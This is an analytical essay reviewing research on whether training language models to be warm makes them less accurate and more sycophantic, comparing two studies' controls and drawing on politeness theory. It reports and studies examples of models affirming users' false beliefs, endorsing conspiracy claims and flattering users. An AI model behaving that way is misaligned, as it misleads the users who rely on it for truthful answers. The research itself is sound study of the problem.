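# Is the Tradeoff Between Warmth and Truthfulness Intrinsic or an Artifact of Training?

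## Warmth, truthfulness and what it would mean for them to conflict

Companies increasingly train their chatbots to sound friendly and caring, and many people now bring them their troubles as well as their questions. The friendlier versions can be less reliable. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that training five language models (programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) to write more warmly made a wrong answer 7.43 percentage points (pp) more likely on average. Warmth and truthfulness may inherently conflict, in machines as in people. Or models may have learned this link from the way people write, or from the ratings that companies collect to train them, in which case different training could remove it.

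In an example adapted from the same paper, a user tells a chatbot that they have been feeling down, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. The reply can be warm or cold, and it can be true or false.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm sorry things have been so heavy. The Earth is round, though, and I'm happy to go through how we know, or just to hear about your week." | "So sorry you're feeling low! And you're right, the Earth is flat!" |
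| Cold | "The Earth is not flat. It's a sphere." | "Yes. The Earth is flat." |

The warm falsehood and the cold truth are modelled on replies that Ibrahim and colleagues use to illustrate a warmth-trained model and its original; the other two are invented. The warm and true reply was easy to write, which shows that a reply can be both kind and true. The dispute is about whether making a speaker warmer also tends to make it less truthful. The curt "yes" in the table's last cell endorses the user's mistake as fully as the gushing version does, so agreeing with people is different from being warm to them, though the two may be linked.

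### Warmth

The usual psychological account of warmth is the stereotype content model. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people who meet a stranger need to know whether the stranger means well and can act on those intentions. They call perceived good intent warmth and perceived ability competence. Americans, for instance, tend to see older people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but not very warm. People also judge warmth sooner than competence and give it more weight.

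Warmth, in this sense, is the degree to which someone's words or manner lead others to infer friendly, caring intent. Because it depends on what an observer infers, the idea applies to machines without any claim that they have intentions. In text, warmth consists of fairly specific habits. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues, includes instructions for making ordinary chatbot responses warm: express empathy for the person's particular situation, reassure them, validate their feelings, use an inclusive "we", write as if to a trusted friend, and preserve every factual detail. None of these instructions requires saying anything false. "Validate their feelings" comes closest, but one can treat a person's sadness as understandable and still tell them that the Earth is round.

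The psychological account of warmth overlaps with honesty, though, because Fiske and colleagues count sincerity, trustworthiness and morality among the warm traits, along with friendliness and helpfulness. If warmth includes honesty, a study that finds warm people to be honest has partly measured honesty twice. Later work splits the dimension. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* describes a morality component (honest, sincere, trustworthy) and a sociability component (open, friendly, likeable), with morality having the stronger influence on impressions. Sociability is the component that might plausibly reduce truthfulness. The definition of warmth given above therefore leaves out honesty, so that any relation between the two is a finding rather than a result of how warmth is defined.

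Flattery seems warm only until the listener recognizes it as insincere. Fiske and colleagues report that observers treat nice behavior as weak evidence of good intent, because even unkind people can be nice when it suits them, while one mean or deceptive act can destroy a reputation for warmth.

### Agreeableness, and where questionnaires put honesty

Most of the research on people concerns agreeableness, one of the Big Five, the broad personality traits that most personality psychologists work with. It covers compassion, politeness, trust and a wish for harmony. Agreeableness is a lasting disposition, whereas warmth is an impression, so a ruthless salesman can come across as warm and a soft-hearted person can seem gruff.

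Psychologists divide broad personality traits into narrower ones called facets, but they disagree about the facets of agreeableness. *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures* (2018) analyzed 1,205 people's answers to 131 questions from 22 existing scales, and the results favored five facets: compassion, morality, trust, affability and modesty. Few questionnaires cover all five. The NEO Personality Inventory, a longer questionnaire, uses six facets introduced in *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness*, while the popular and shorter Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) uses three. HEXACO, a rival model with six broad traits instead of five, separates honesty from agreeableness.

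| Questionnaire | Facets of agreeableness | Honesty inside the scale? | Yielding inside the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO Personality Inventory | Trust, Straightforwardness, Altruism, Compliance, Modesty, Tender-Mindedness | Yes, as Straightforwardness | Yes, as Compliance |
| BFI-2 | Compassion, Respectfulness, Trust | No facet for it | Partly: Respectfulness overlaps with Compliance |
| HEXACO | Forgivingness, Gentleness, Flexibility, Patience | No, Honesty-Humility is a separate dimension | Yes, as Flexibility |

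On the NEO inventory, people who report being frank score higher on agreeableness, so some correlation between agreeableness and honesty is built into the measure. People who report giving way in disputes also score higher, through the Compliance facet, which builds in some correlation between agreeableness and conformity. The first effect makes agreeable people look more truthful, and the second makes them look less so. A total score that includes both could therefore show no relation to truthfulness even if its facets had strong ones.

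HEXACO separates these ingredients better than the Big Five scales do. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, describe low scorers on Honesty-Humility as people who flatter others to get what they want. High scorers on the Flexibility facet of Agreeableness avoid arguments and go along with other people's suggestions, "even when these may be unreasonable." So the courtier, who is low in Honesty-Humility, differs in personality from the pushover, who is high in Agreeableness, even though both might say the same words to a flat-Earth believer. Another questionnaire, the Big Five Aspect Scales, splits agreeableness into compassion and politeness, as in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*. This split is useful because caring about someone and avoiding friction with them may have different effects on what one tells them.

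It is unsettled whether honesty is separate from agreeableness. In *Incorporating prosocial vs. antisocial trait content in Big Five measurement*, Denissen, Soto and colleagues (2022) tried to write a separate honesty-humility scale for the BFI-2, but it correlated 0.59 with the existing agreeableness scale among 800 volunteers. They concluded that honesty-humility works best as a facet of agreeableness. In *Relations between the Arabic BFI-2 and HEXACO-60 scales among Kuwaiti Undergraduates*, however, Alansari (2024) gave 1,536 students the BFI-2 and HEXACO's Honesty-Humility questions and found only weak relations between the two. The wording of the questions probably explains a good part of the difference. A claim that agreeable people are honest, or dishonest, means little unless the reader knows which questionnaire the researchers used.

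### Accuracy, candor, conformity and sycophancy

"Truthfulness" here covers both accuracy and candor, and a speaker can have either without the other.

Accuracy is how often judgments or answers are correct. Candor is saying what one believes when it is unwelcome, as when a friend tells a hopeful novelist that the manuscript drags. The friend may be a poor judge of novels and still be candid. A friend who thinks the book is dull but praises it anyway tells a prosocial lie, a false statement meant to benefit or spare the listener. That friend's private judgment of the book may still be accurate.

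Conformity means changing a stated judgment to match other people's. A nurse who reads a dose as 5 milliliters, hears three colleagues say 10, and then also says 10 has conformed. This may be sensible if the colleagues had a better view of the label. In a model, sycophancy means affirming a user's beliefs, work or conduct beyond what the evidence supports. In a simple example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London. A model that answers "London" is sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, withdrawn by the company within days, that made the chatbot validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them toward impulsive actions.

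These distinctions help identify why a model gave a wrong answer. Suppose a model tells the sad user that the Earth is flat. Training may have damaged its store of facts, or the facts may be intact and the model may have changed its answer to agree with the user. Asking the same question without the user's opinion can distinguish the two. If the model now answers that the Earth is a sphere, its knowledge is intact and the fault is sycophancy. Because it is awkward to talk about what a machine "believes", the same comparison can serve as a workable stand-in for candor. It tests whether the answer a model gives when nobody has expressed a view stays the same when the user would prefer a different one.

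### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of building a chatbot, developers train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model has learned many facts and the patterns of human conversation, including what people tend to write back to someone who is sad.

The next step is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. OpenAI describes using a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or earlier models. This step turns a text predictor into something that answers questions.

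Developers then collect preference data, which records the choices of raters who see two responses to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, treats the score as an estimate of a hidden utility function that the raters' noisy choices only partly reveal. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually keep the model fairly close to its base policy, the distribution of responses it gives before this optimization. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference data.

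Suppose raters compare the warm falsehood in the table above with the cold truth, and six in ten pick the warm falsehood. They may have liked the sympathy and put up with the error, or they may have liked being agreed with. Unless the data also contain comparisons between a warm truth and a warm falsehood, the reward model cannot separate sympathy from agreement, and it may reward both.

Real systems are partly protected against this because they combine several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like the response, and the balance among these shapes the model's behavior.

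Researchers can also alter a trained model without retraining it. They add or remove a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that changes one trait of the output. They can use this method to study whether warmth and sycophancy are separate within the model.

### Three explanations and what would count against them

One explanation is that the goals of warmth and truthfulness themselves conflict. A speaker who cares how the listener feels has a reason to avoid saying what hurts, so when the truth hurts, being kind and being accurate are reasons to say different things. A good reply that is both warm and true doesn't refute this explanation, which is about what happens across many conversations where the speaker has both goals. Evidence against it would be a group of speakers, human or machine, who are clearly warmer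 than others and no less truthful when the truth is unwelcome. Performance on neutral questions wouldn't settle the matter, because the truthful answers to those questions don't hurt the listener.

Another possibility is that models learned the link from human writing. Ibrahim and colleagues began from the hypothesis that warm phrasing in human text tends to appear with accommodating behavior, such as avoiding direct contradiction, so training that strengthens the phrasing also strengthens the accommodation. On this account, a model doesn't need a goal of being kind. It only reproduces a correlation, which might reflect nothing more than social convention. A base model, trained on human text and never on ratings, would be evidence against this hypothesis if it endorsed false beliefs no more often when writing warmly than when writing coldly. This test has become harder to run because text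 collections gathered since about late 2023 contain a great deal of chatbot output, so a recent base model may have copied sycophancy that preference training put into an older model.

The remaining explanation is that the tradeoff comes from the preference data. Raters and users like agreement, the reward model learns to score it highly, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update fits this explanation. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The explanation would be less plausible if warmth reduced truthfulness just as much in a model trained without preference data, or with preference data in which raters did not favor agreeable errors.

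All of these could be partly right. People provide the preference ratings and write most of the pretraining text, so if kindness and truth conflict in people, a model will learn the conflict from both kinds of data. But each explanation calls for a different remedy. Developers can correct a bias in preference data by collecting better comparisons. To correct a habit learned from human writing, they would need examples of warm disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, which Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. If the goals themselves conflict, better data can reduce the tradeoff but not eliminate it, and developers will have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

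## What happened when language models were trained to be warmer

Testing whether warmth reduces truthfulness requires pairs of models that differ in warmth and as little else as possible. Ibrahim and colleagues made such pairs by rewriting a chatbot's responses in a friendlier voice and training other models on the result. They took the responses from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users. They selected 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 responses, divided equally among factual, creative, technical, advice-seeking, refused and miscellaneous requests. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o make every response warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same, and checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

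They then fine-tuned five models from 2024: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o itself. The numbers before "B" are billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Warmth rose steeply over two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. They scored warmth automatically, using an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how much more likely a text was to follow a phrase such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

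All ten models then answered four sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and Disinfo covers conspiracy theories and other disinformation. MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The researchers used all 125 Disinfo questions and 500 from each of the other sets. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers right or wrong. On a sample of responses, its marks matched one human grader's 90% of the time and another's 86%.

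Each question came in 18 versions. Some were plain, and others included a personal remark showing that the user was happy, sad or angry, that they felt close to the model, looked up to it or ordered it about, or that the stakes were high or low. Every version also had a second form in which the user stated a false belief. This produced about 440,000 marked responses.

### How large the effect was

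On plain questions, warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points, based on a regression that adjusts for the model and the question set. The original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the question set, so errors rose by about 60% in relative terms. Some of the new errors were serious. In an example from the University of Oxford's press release on the study, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, an original model's answer was that Hitler had killed himself in Berlin in 1945. The warm version's answer invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and suggested that declassified documents supported his escape to Argentina.

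When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. Most of that gap was a loss of accuracy that appeared whatever the user believed, though the warm models also became somewhat more sycophantic, meaning more likely to change an answer to suit the user. In the regression from the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the gap was 7.6 points when the user stated no belief, and a false belief added 3.4.

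Sadness made a larger difference. When the user sounded sad, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points, even when the user had expressed no opinion about the answer. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Anger, happiness and closeness had no clear effect.

The paper's abstract gives an increase in errors of "+10 to +30 percentage points", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. The preprint's results for each model explain most of the discrepancy. This table shows how many percentage points warm training added to each model's error rate, averaged over the four question sets.

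| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

Across all 18 versions of the questions, the gap reached 10 points in about a third of the model-version combinations, nearly all of them involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The abstract's "10 to 30" therefore describes the worse-affected models and conditions, while the average for plain questions is 7.43 points. Readers who see only the abstract will probably take the range as typical, as the Oxford press release did. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in a release from their own institute, wrote that warm chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate", which confuses percent with percentage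 points. In the worst case in the table, Qwen-32B went from 76.8% correct to 49.3%, a fall of 27.5 points, or 36% of its original accuracy.

The average effect of sadness also doesn't hold for every model. The effect was large in Qwen-32B and both Llamas, but in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, warm training did less harm with sad users than on plain questions. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five before warm training, so a more capable model may be better at comforting someone while still answering accurately, but one model is weak evidence for that.

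### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, which alone would produce more wrong answers. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores barely changed, except that Llama-8B dropped from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. These results rule out a general loss of knowledge or reasoning in the four larger models and make weakened safety training an unlikely cause of the errors. One plausible reason the same models did worse on the other questions is that the warmer style matters only when a model writes freely, and a multiple-choice question leaves little room for it.

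The result on refusals may not hold for other models or other tests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that generic warmth training made models less safe, while another version of the training made every model both warmer and safer. The training examples seem to affect a good deal of what a model learns along with warmth.

Differences in response length explain very little of the effect of warm training. Warm models wrote shorter responses, 734 characters on average against 877, and longer responses were slightly more often correct, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

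The most important control was a set of cold models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations after GPT-4o had rewritten the responses to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If fine-tuning on this material were harmful in itself, the cold models should have become worse too, but they didn't. In the preprint's figures, Qwen-32B stayed within about a point of its original accuracy, and Llama-70B became 4 to 8 points more accurate. In the published paper, cold models outperformed warm ones by a statistically significant margin in 79% of conditions. The University of Oxford release concludes that "warmth itself is the cause" of the warm models' decline.

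That goes a little too far, because a cold response isn't simply an ordinary response without warmth. According to the preprint, the researchers produced the cold data by having GPT-4o strip the warmth from responses it had already warmed, and they asked it for information-focused text. Training on such text might improve a model's answers, as Llama-70B's gain suggests, and that improvement could hide damage from training on the conversations themselves. The GPT-4o comparison is also weaker because the researchers trained the cold version at a lower learning rate than the warm one, which changes a model less. They did this because cold training was less stable. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. The cold control shows that fine-tuning on these conversations need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show how a model would have fared if the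 responses had kept their original tone.

Finally, the researchers asked ordinary models to be warm through a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The prompt contained much the same advice on warmth that GPT-4o had followed when rewriting the data. Qwen-32B's error rate rose by about 4 points on plain questions and 9 points when the user stated a false belief. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so damage from training can't explain this rise. Llama-70B, however, became 4 points more accurate on plain questions and lost accuracy mainly when the user was both upset and mistaken, so prompting a model to be warm doesn't reliably reduce its accuracy.

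Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm will have these effects. Their models had already been through ordinary assistant training, so bias in preference data could have created the link between warmth and inaccuracy, and warmth training could have only strengthened it.

### A reply that blames the training data

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that was missing from the earlier study. They took a larger sample of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and made three versions of it. The first kept the original responses. In the second, GPT-4o rewrote every response using the earlier study's warmth prompt. The third used what the researchers call adaptive tone, which was direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm when a user was mistaken, professional for medical, legal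 and safety matters, and warm for emotional ones.

They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3-8B. They then ran eleven tests covering mathematics, logic, programming, factual recall, medicine, safety, honesty, sycophancy and the empathy of counselling responses.

Training on the unaltered responses lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones, and in DeepSeek it lowered them more. DeepSeek's score on GSM8K fell from 0.82 to 0.55 after training on the unaltered responses and to 0.59 after training on the warm ones. Its score on TriviaQA fell from 0.49 to 0.35 with the unaltered responses and to 0.44 with the warm ones. Llama's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.74 to 0.65 in both cases. The published table contains 30 comparisons between the two versions, not counting the counselling test, where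 warm training has an obvious advantage. The warm version scored higher in 16 of them and lower in 11.

Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model trains on and the tasks it is later tested on. ShareGPT consists of long, meandering chats, whereas most of the tests are single questions that require precise answers. Training on these chats may make a model worse at answering such questions, regardless of how friendly the chats are.

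If so, training data closer to the tests should do less harm. The researchers assembled 4,803 examples from sources such as mathematics problems, medical exams, safety questions and counselling sessions. GPT-4o wrote two sets of responses to them, one warm throughout and one with an adaptive tone. Most of the loss disappeared with this task-aligned data. Warm training on it lowered Llama's score by only 0.01 on GSM8K and not at all on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA, and DeepSeek's scores didn't fall on any of the three. Some of this is unsurprising, since the data included practice problems from GSM8K, but it included no questions from TruthfulQA or TriviaQA, so the models weren't just rehearsing those tests.

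In small models, at least, ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT can lower scores as much as warm fine-tuning does, which seriously challenges the claim that warmth itself causes the drop. A researcher who compared only the original and warm models would have attributed the whole drop to warmth.

### Where warmth still did harm

Shi and colleagues' own tables nevertheless contain evidence that warmth matters. The clearest comes from MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. One of its 125 items asks for a persuasive article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Higher scores mean more honesty.

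| Training | Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT, unaltered | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| ShareGPT, warm | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| ShareGPT, adaptive tone | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Task-aligned, warm | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Task-aligned, adaptive tone | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Warm training on the task-aligned data made all three models less honest. Distribution shift can't be the whole explanation, because the adaptive versions were trained on the same user messages and scored 0.07 to 0.29 higher than the warm versions. The two versions were trained on different responses, which may have differed in more than tone. GPT-4o wrote the two sets separately, and it may have conceded more when it had to be warm to a mistaken user. If so, the warm models learned from examples that already linked warmth with agreement.

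These scores deserve some caution. Qwen's drop of 0.09 is about 11 answers out of 125 and could be chance, although Llama's drop of 0.23 is too large for that. The scores also vary in ways that are hard to explain. Training on unaltered ShareGPT conversations doubled Qwen's honesty score but cut DeepSeek's by more than a third.

It is also unclear how warm the task-aligned models became. On the counselling test, which scores empathy from 1 to 5, warm ShareGPT training had raised Llama from 3.47 to 4.28 and DeepSeek from 3.55 to 4.49. Warm task-aligned training raised them only to 3.61 and 3.64, and it lowered Qwen's score. These models may have lost so little accuracy partly because they gained so little warmth. Shi and colleagues consider the counselling test too narrow because it has only 100 distinct questions, and they trained their own empathy raters. Those raters and two large language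 models scored the warm-trained version as the most empathetic in 17 of 18 comparisons, but often by a small margin.

The same part of their work casts doubt on the automatic warmth score in the earlier study. The score matched people's judgments of which of two responses was more empathetic only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, apparently because it favors short text. The warm models in the earlier study did write shorter responses, so the evidence that they were really warmer comes mostly from that study's human ratings.

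Adaptive tone did better than uniform warmth on honesty, and also on sycophancy in two of the three models. But it succeeded largely by using less warmth. Only 17% of the task-aligned examples had a warm response, and all of those came from mental health conversations, where there is rarely a factual error to correct. This is a sensible design for a chatbot, but it doesn't show that a model can be warm *while* correcting someone, which is the case that matters here.

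The sycophancy results are weak evidence for either side. Llama disagreed with the user on only 3.7% of questions before training, so warm training could hardly have made it more agreeable. The rate was still 3.7% after warm task-aligned training and was 9.6% after the adaptive version. The questions also concern philosophy, politics and opinions about language research, which often have no correct answer, so siding with the user isn't necessarily a failure of truthfulness, as it would be if the model told a flat-Earth believer that the Earth is flat.

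Shi and colleagues also tested warm system prompts, and the results are difficult to reconcile with their argument, because a prompt involves no training and so can't cause the distribution shift they describe. When they gave Llama-8B the earlier study's warmth prompt, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on TruthfulQA, from 0.55 to 0.43 on MedQA, and from 0.43 to 0.22 on another test of medical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, fell from 0.73 to 0.62 on TriviaQA, though that test required an exact match, so correct answers in chattier wording may have been marked wrong. Prompts that also required accuracy avoided most of these losses.

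The prompt had the opposite effect on Llama's mathematics, raising its GSM8K score from 0.39 to 0.65. This is probably because the comparison prompt required a concise answer, while the warmth prompt encouraged the model to talk, and so perhaps to work through the problem. The same Llama model scored 77% in the earlier study, where models could reason step by step. Some of Shi and colleagues' mathematics scores therefore reflect how much the model could reason before answering, as well as its mathematical ability.

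In their last experiment, they rewarded empathy directly by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning. Another model scored how well each response showed understanding of the user's feelings, expressed care and met the user's unspoken needs. Smaller reward terms penalized excessive length and favored general quality, including accuracy as rated by the scoring model. No part of the reward checked answers against known facts. After 500 steps, the counselling score had risen from 3.59 to 3.92, while factual recall on TriviaQA had fallen from 0.35 to 0.29 and honesty on MASK from 0.26 to 0.20. Scores on mathematics and TruthfulQA stayed the same.

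Those losses suggest that a reward for empathy can reduce truthfulness, but this was one run of one small model. It also lacked the control that Shi and colleagues had faulted the earlier study for omitting. Without a model trained by the same method for a reward unrelated to empathy, one can't tell how much of the loss came from the empathy reward and how much from the training itself.

### Opposite findings about emotional users

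The two papers also seem to disagree about what happens when a user is upset. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness made warm models less accurate, while Shi and colleagues found that emotion made models more honest.

The latter result comes from EMOFACT, a test that takes 1,664 questions from ten of the researchers' other tests and adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, making 13,312 emotional versions. The researchers tested Llama and DeepSeek in their original, warm and adaptive forms, using the task-aligned data. Honesty on MASK rose in all six cases, by 0.05 to 0.24, and the models also agreed with users slightly less. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotional language may put a model into a more careful mode.

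Much of this apparent honesty may be caution. If a desperate user asks for an article claiming that the moon landing was faked, a model can avoid lying by declining and expressing concern, without having to correct the user. The medical results fit this reading. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six cases. The original Llama fell the most, from 0.43 to 0.29, and sometimes directed users to crisis services instead of answering their questions. Such a reply would score well on a test of whether the model repeats falsehoods, even though it doesn't give the right answer.

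In all six cases, honesty also rose more when the emotional sentence came after the question than before it. For the original Llama, the gain was 0.24 when the sentence came after, and there was no gain when it came first. Ibrahim and colleagues put the emotional remark first.

EMOFACT mainly compares a model's answers with and without emotion, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether emotion widens the gap between a warm model and its original. EMOFACT's figures allow a rough version of the second comparison on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the factual sets both papers used. Across the two models, emotion increased the warm version's disadvantage in three of six comparisons, reduced it in one and made no difference in two. No change was larger than about 5 points. With 200 questions in each set, these results are too noisy to confirm an effect of sadness. They don't refute one either,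 since the average effect in the earlier study was only about 4.5 points and EMOFACT's figures average sadness with three other emotions.

### The experiment that would reconcile them

The main disagreement is about the controls. Training on coldly rewritten responses did no harm, while training on the unchanged responses did as much harm as training on warm rewrites. Both results can be right, because the experiments differed in other ways besides the tone of their control responses.

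| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Responses rewritten to be cold | Responses left unaltered |
| Result of the control | No harm, and a gain in Llama-70B | About as much harm as warm training |
| Models in the control | Qwen-32B, Llama-70B, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8 billion parameters |
| ShareGPT training | 1,617 conversations, two passes | 15,870 conversations, one pass |
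| Factual questions | Answered freely | Multiple choice or exact match |

Shi and colleagues used models much smaller than any in the cold control, and small models may be easier to damage. In the earlier study, only the smallest model lost much general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also trained their models on about five times as much text in total, at twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for the models they trained themselves. That gave the models more opportunity to drift from what they had learned before.

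The damage also looks different in the two studies. DeepSeek lost a third of its mathematics score in the reply, while the warm models in the earlier study kept almost all of theirs. Apart from Llama-8B's drop on MMLU, those models lost accuracy mainly on factual questions that they answered in their own words. The two groups may have observed different problems, general forgetting in the reply and something closer to a change in conversational priorities in the earlier study.

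One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would train separate copies of each model from the earlier study, with identical settings, on four versions of the same 1,617 conversations: unaltered, warm, cold, and paraphrased by GPT-4o with no change of tone. The paraphrased version is necessary because GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold responses, and rewriting could have effects of its own. The models would then answer the original questions in their own words, with and without sad remarks and false beliefs added to the questions.

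If the unaltered and paraphrased versions stayed as accurate as the original model and only the warm version got worse, warmth would be the cause. If all three lost as much accuracy, the cause would be training on the conversations themselves, and the cold responses would have masked its effect. I expect both causes to contribute in small models, since they lost accuracy when trained without a change in tone and also when prompted to be warmer without any training. For larger models, the earlier study's explanation still looks more likely, because they kept their general abilities and one of them also did worse under a warm prompt, but nobody has yet run the unaltered control on them.

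## The case that kindness and truth conflict by their nature

The missing control would show whether warm training makes a model less accurate, but not why. If kindness and truth conflict by their nature, the explanation has little to do with training. The same words can inform and please a listener when the truth is welcome. But when the truth hurts, the pain comes from what the listener learns, however gently the speaker puts it. The most informative remark therefore hurts the most, and a remark that spares the listener leaves them misinformed.

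This view implies that the more speakers care about other people's feelings, the less truthful they should be on average, though even kind speakers may sometimes tell painful truths. Psychologists have tested this prediction by making people feel compassion and seeing whether they lie more.

### Politeness and face

*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) explains why speakers of very different languages construct polite sentences in similar ways by their shared concern for "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed on.

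Both criticism and disagreement threaten positive face. Telling someone that the Earth is round threatens their face if they have just said it is flat. The theory therefore covers matters of fact as well as opinions about poems and haircuts.

A speaker with something unwelcome to say can say it bluntly, say it in a friendly way, hedge it, hint at it or keep quiet. Hedges and hints protect the listener's face partly by making the message less clear. But Brown and Levinson also describe cases where bluntness doesn't offend because the remark is obviously meant to help the listener, such as telling a driver that their headlights are on. Other scholars dispute whether the theory fits every culture, but few would deny that people soften bad news.

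### The polite speech model

Brown and Levinson's theory doesn't predict which remark a speaker will choose. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned it into a formula that does. In their running example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how good it was. Ann has a private rating in mind, and each remark she could make has a total utility:

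U = a·I + b·K + c·S − cost

The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and show how much Ann cares about each goal.

- I is informational utility, the natural logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to Ann's true rating after hearing the remark. It is zero if he is certain of the right rating and far below zero if the remark misleads him.
- K is social utility, or kindness. It is the average value to Bob of the ratings he now thinks likely, so it rises with his opinion of his own poem.
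- S is self-presentational utility, the logarithm of the probability that Bob sees in Ann the mixture of honesty and kindness that she wants him to see.

Longer remarks have a higher cost. Ann chooses each remark with probability proportional to e^(α·U), where U is the remark's utility and α measures how reliably she picks the one with the highest utility.

### A bad poem and four remarks

Suppose Ann thinks the poem deserves one heart out of five. *Social reasoning about social reasoning*, a tutorial on this family of models, reports how often people accept a remark such as "It was amazing" as a description of work at each rating. From these rates we can calculate what Bob would believe if he took each remark literally. The table leaves out self-presentation and cost, so Ann gives weight a to informing Bob and 1 − a to his feelings. One heart is worth 0 to Bob and five hearts are worth 4.

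| Remark | Bob's belief in one heart | I | K | Total, a = 0.2 | Total, a = 0.4 | Total, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 60% | −0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.12 | **−0.30** |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 33% | −1.10 | 1.13 | 0.68 | **0.24** | −0.65 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 1.3% | −4.37 | 2.68 | 1.27 | −0.14 | −2.96 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.4% | −5.41 | 3.53 | **1.74** | −0.05 | −3.62 |

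For example, "It was terrible" leaves Bob 60% sure of the true rating, and the logarithm of 0.60 is about −0.52. With a weight of 0.4 on information, the total is 0.4 × (−0.52) + 0.6 × 0.54, or about 0.12.

The lie is Ann's best choice when the weight on information is below about 0.36. "It wasn't amazing" is best from there to about 0.50, and "It was terrible" is best above that. So as Ann cares more about Bob's feelings, she moves from the truth to something vaguer and then to a lie. None of the four remarks is best for both goals.

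The conflict disappears if the poem deserves five hearts, because "It was amazing" is then both the kindest and the most informative of the four remarks, so it scores highest whatever the weights. For a three-heart poem the conflict is milder, and the false "It was amazing" scores highest only when the weight on information is below about 0.26.

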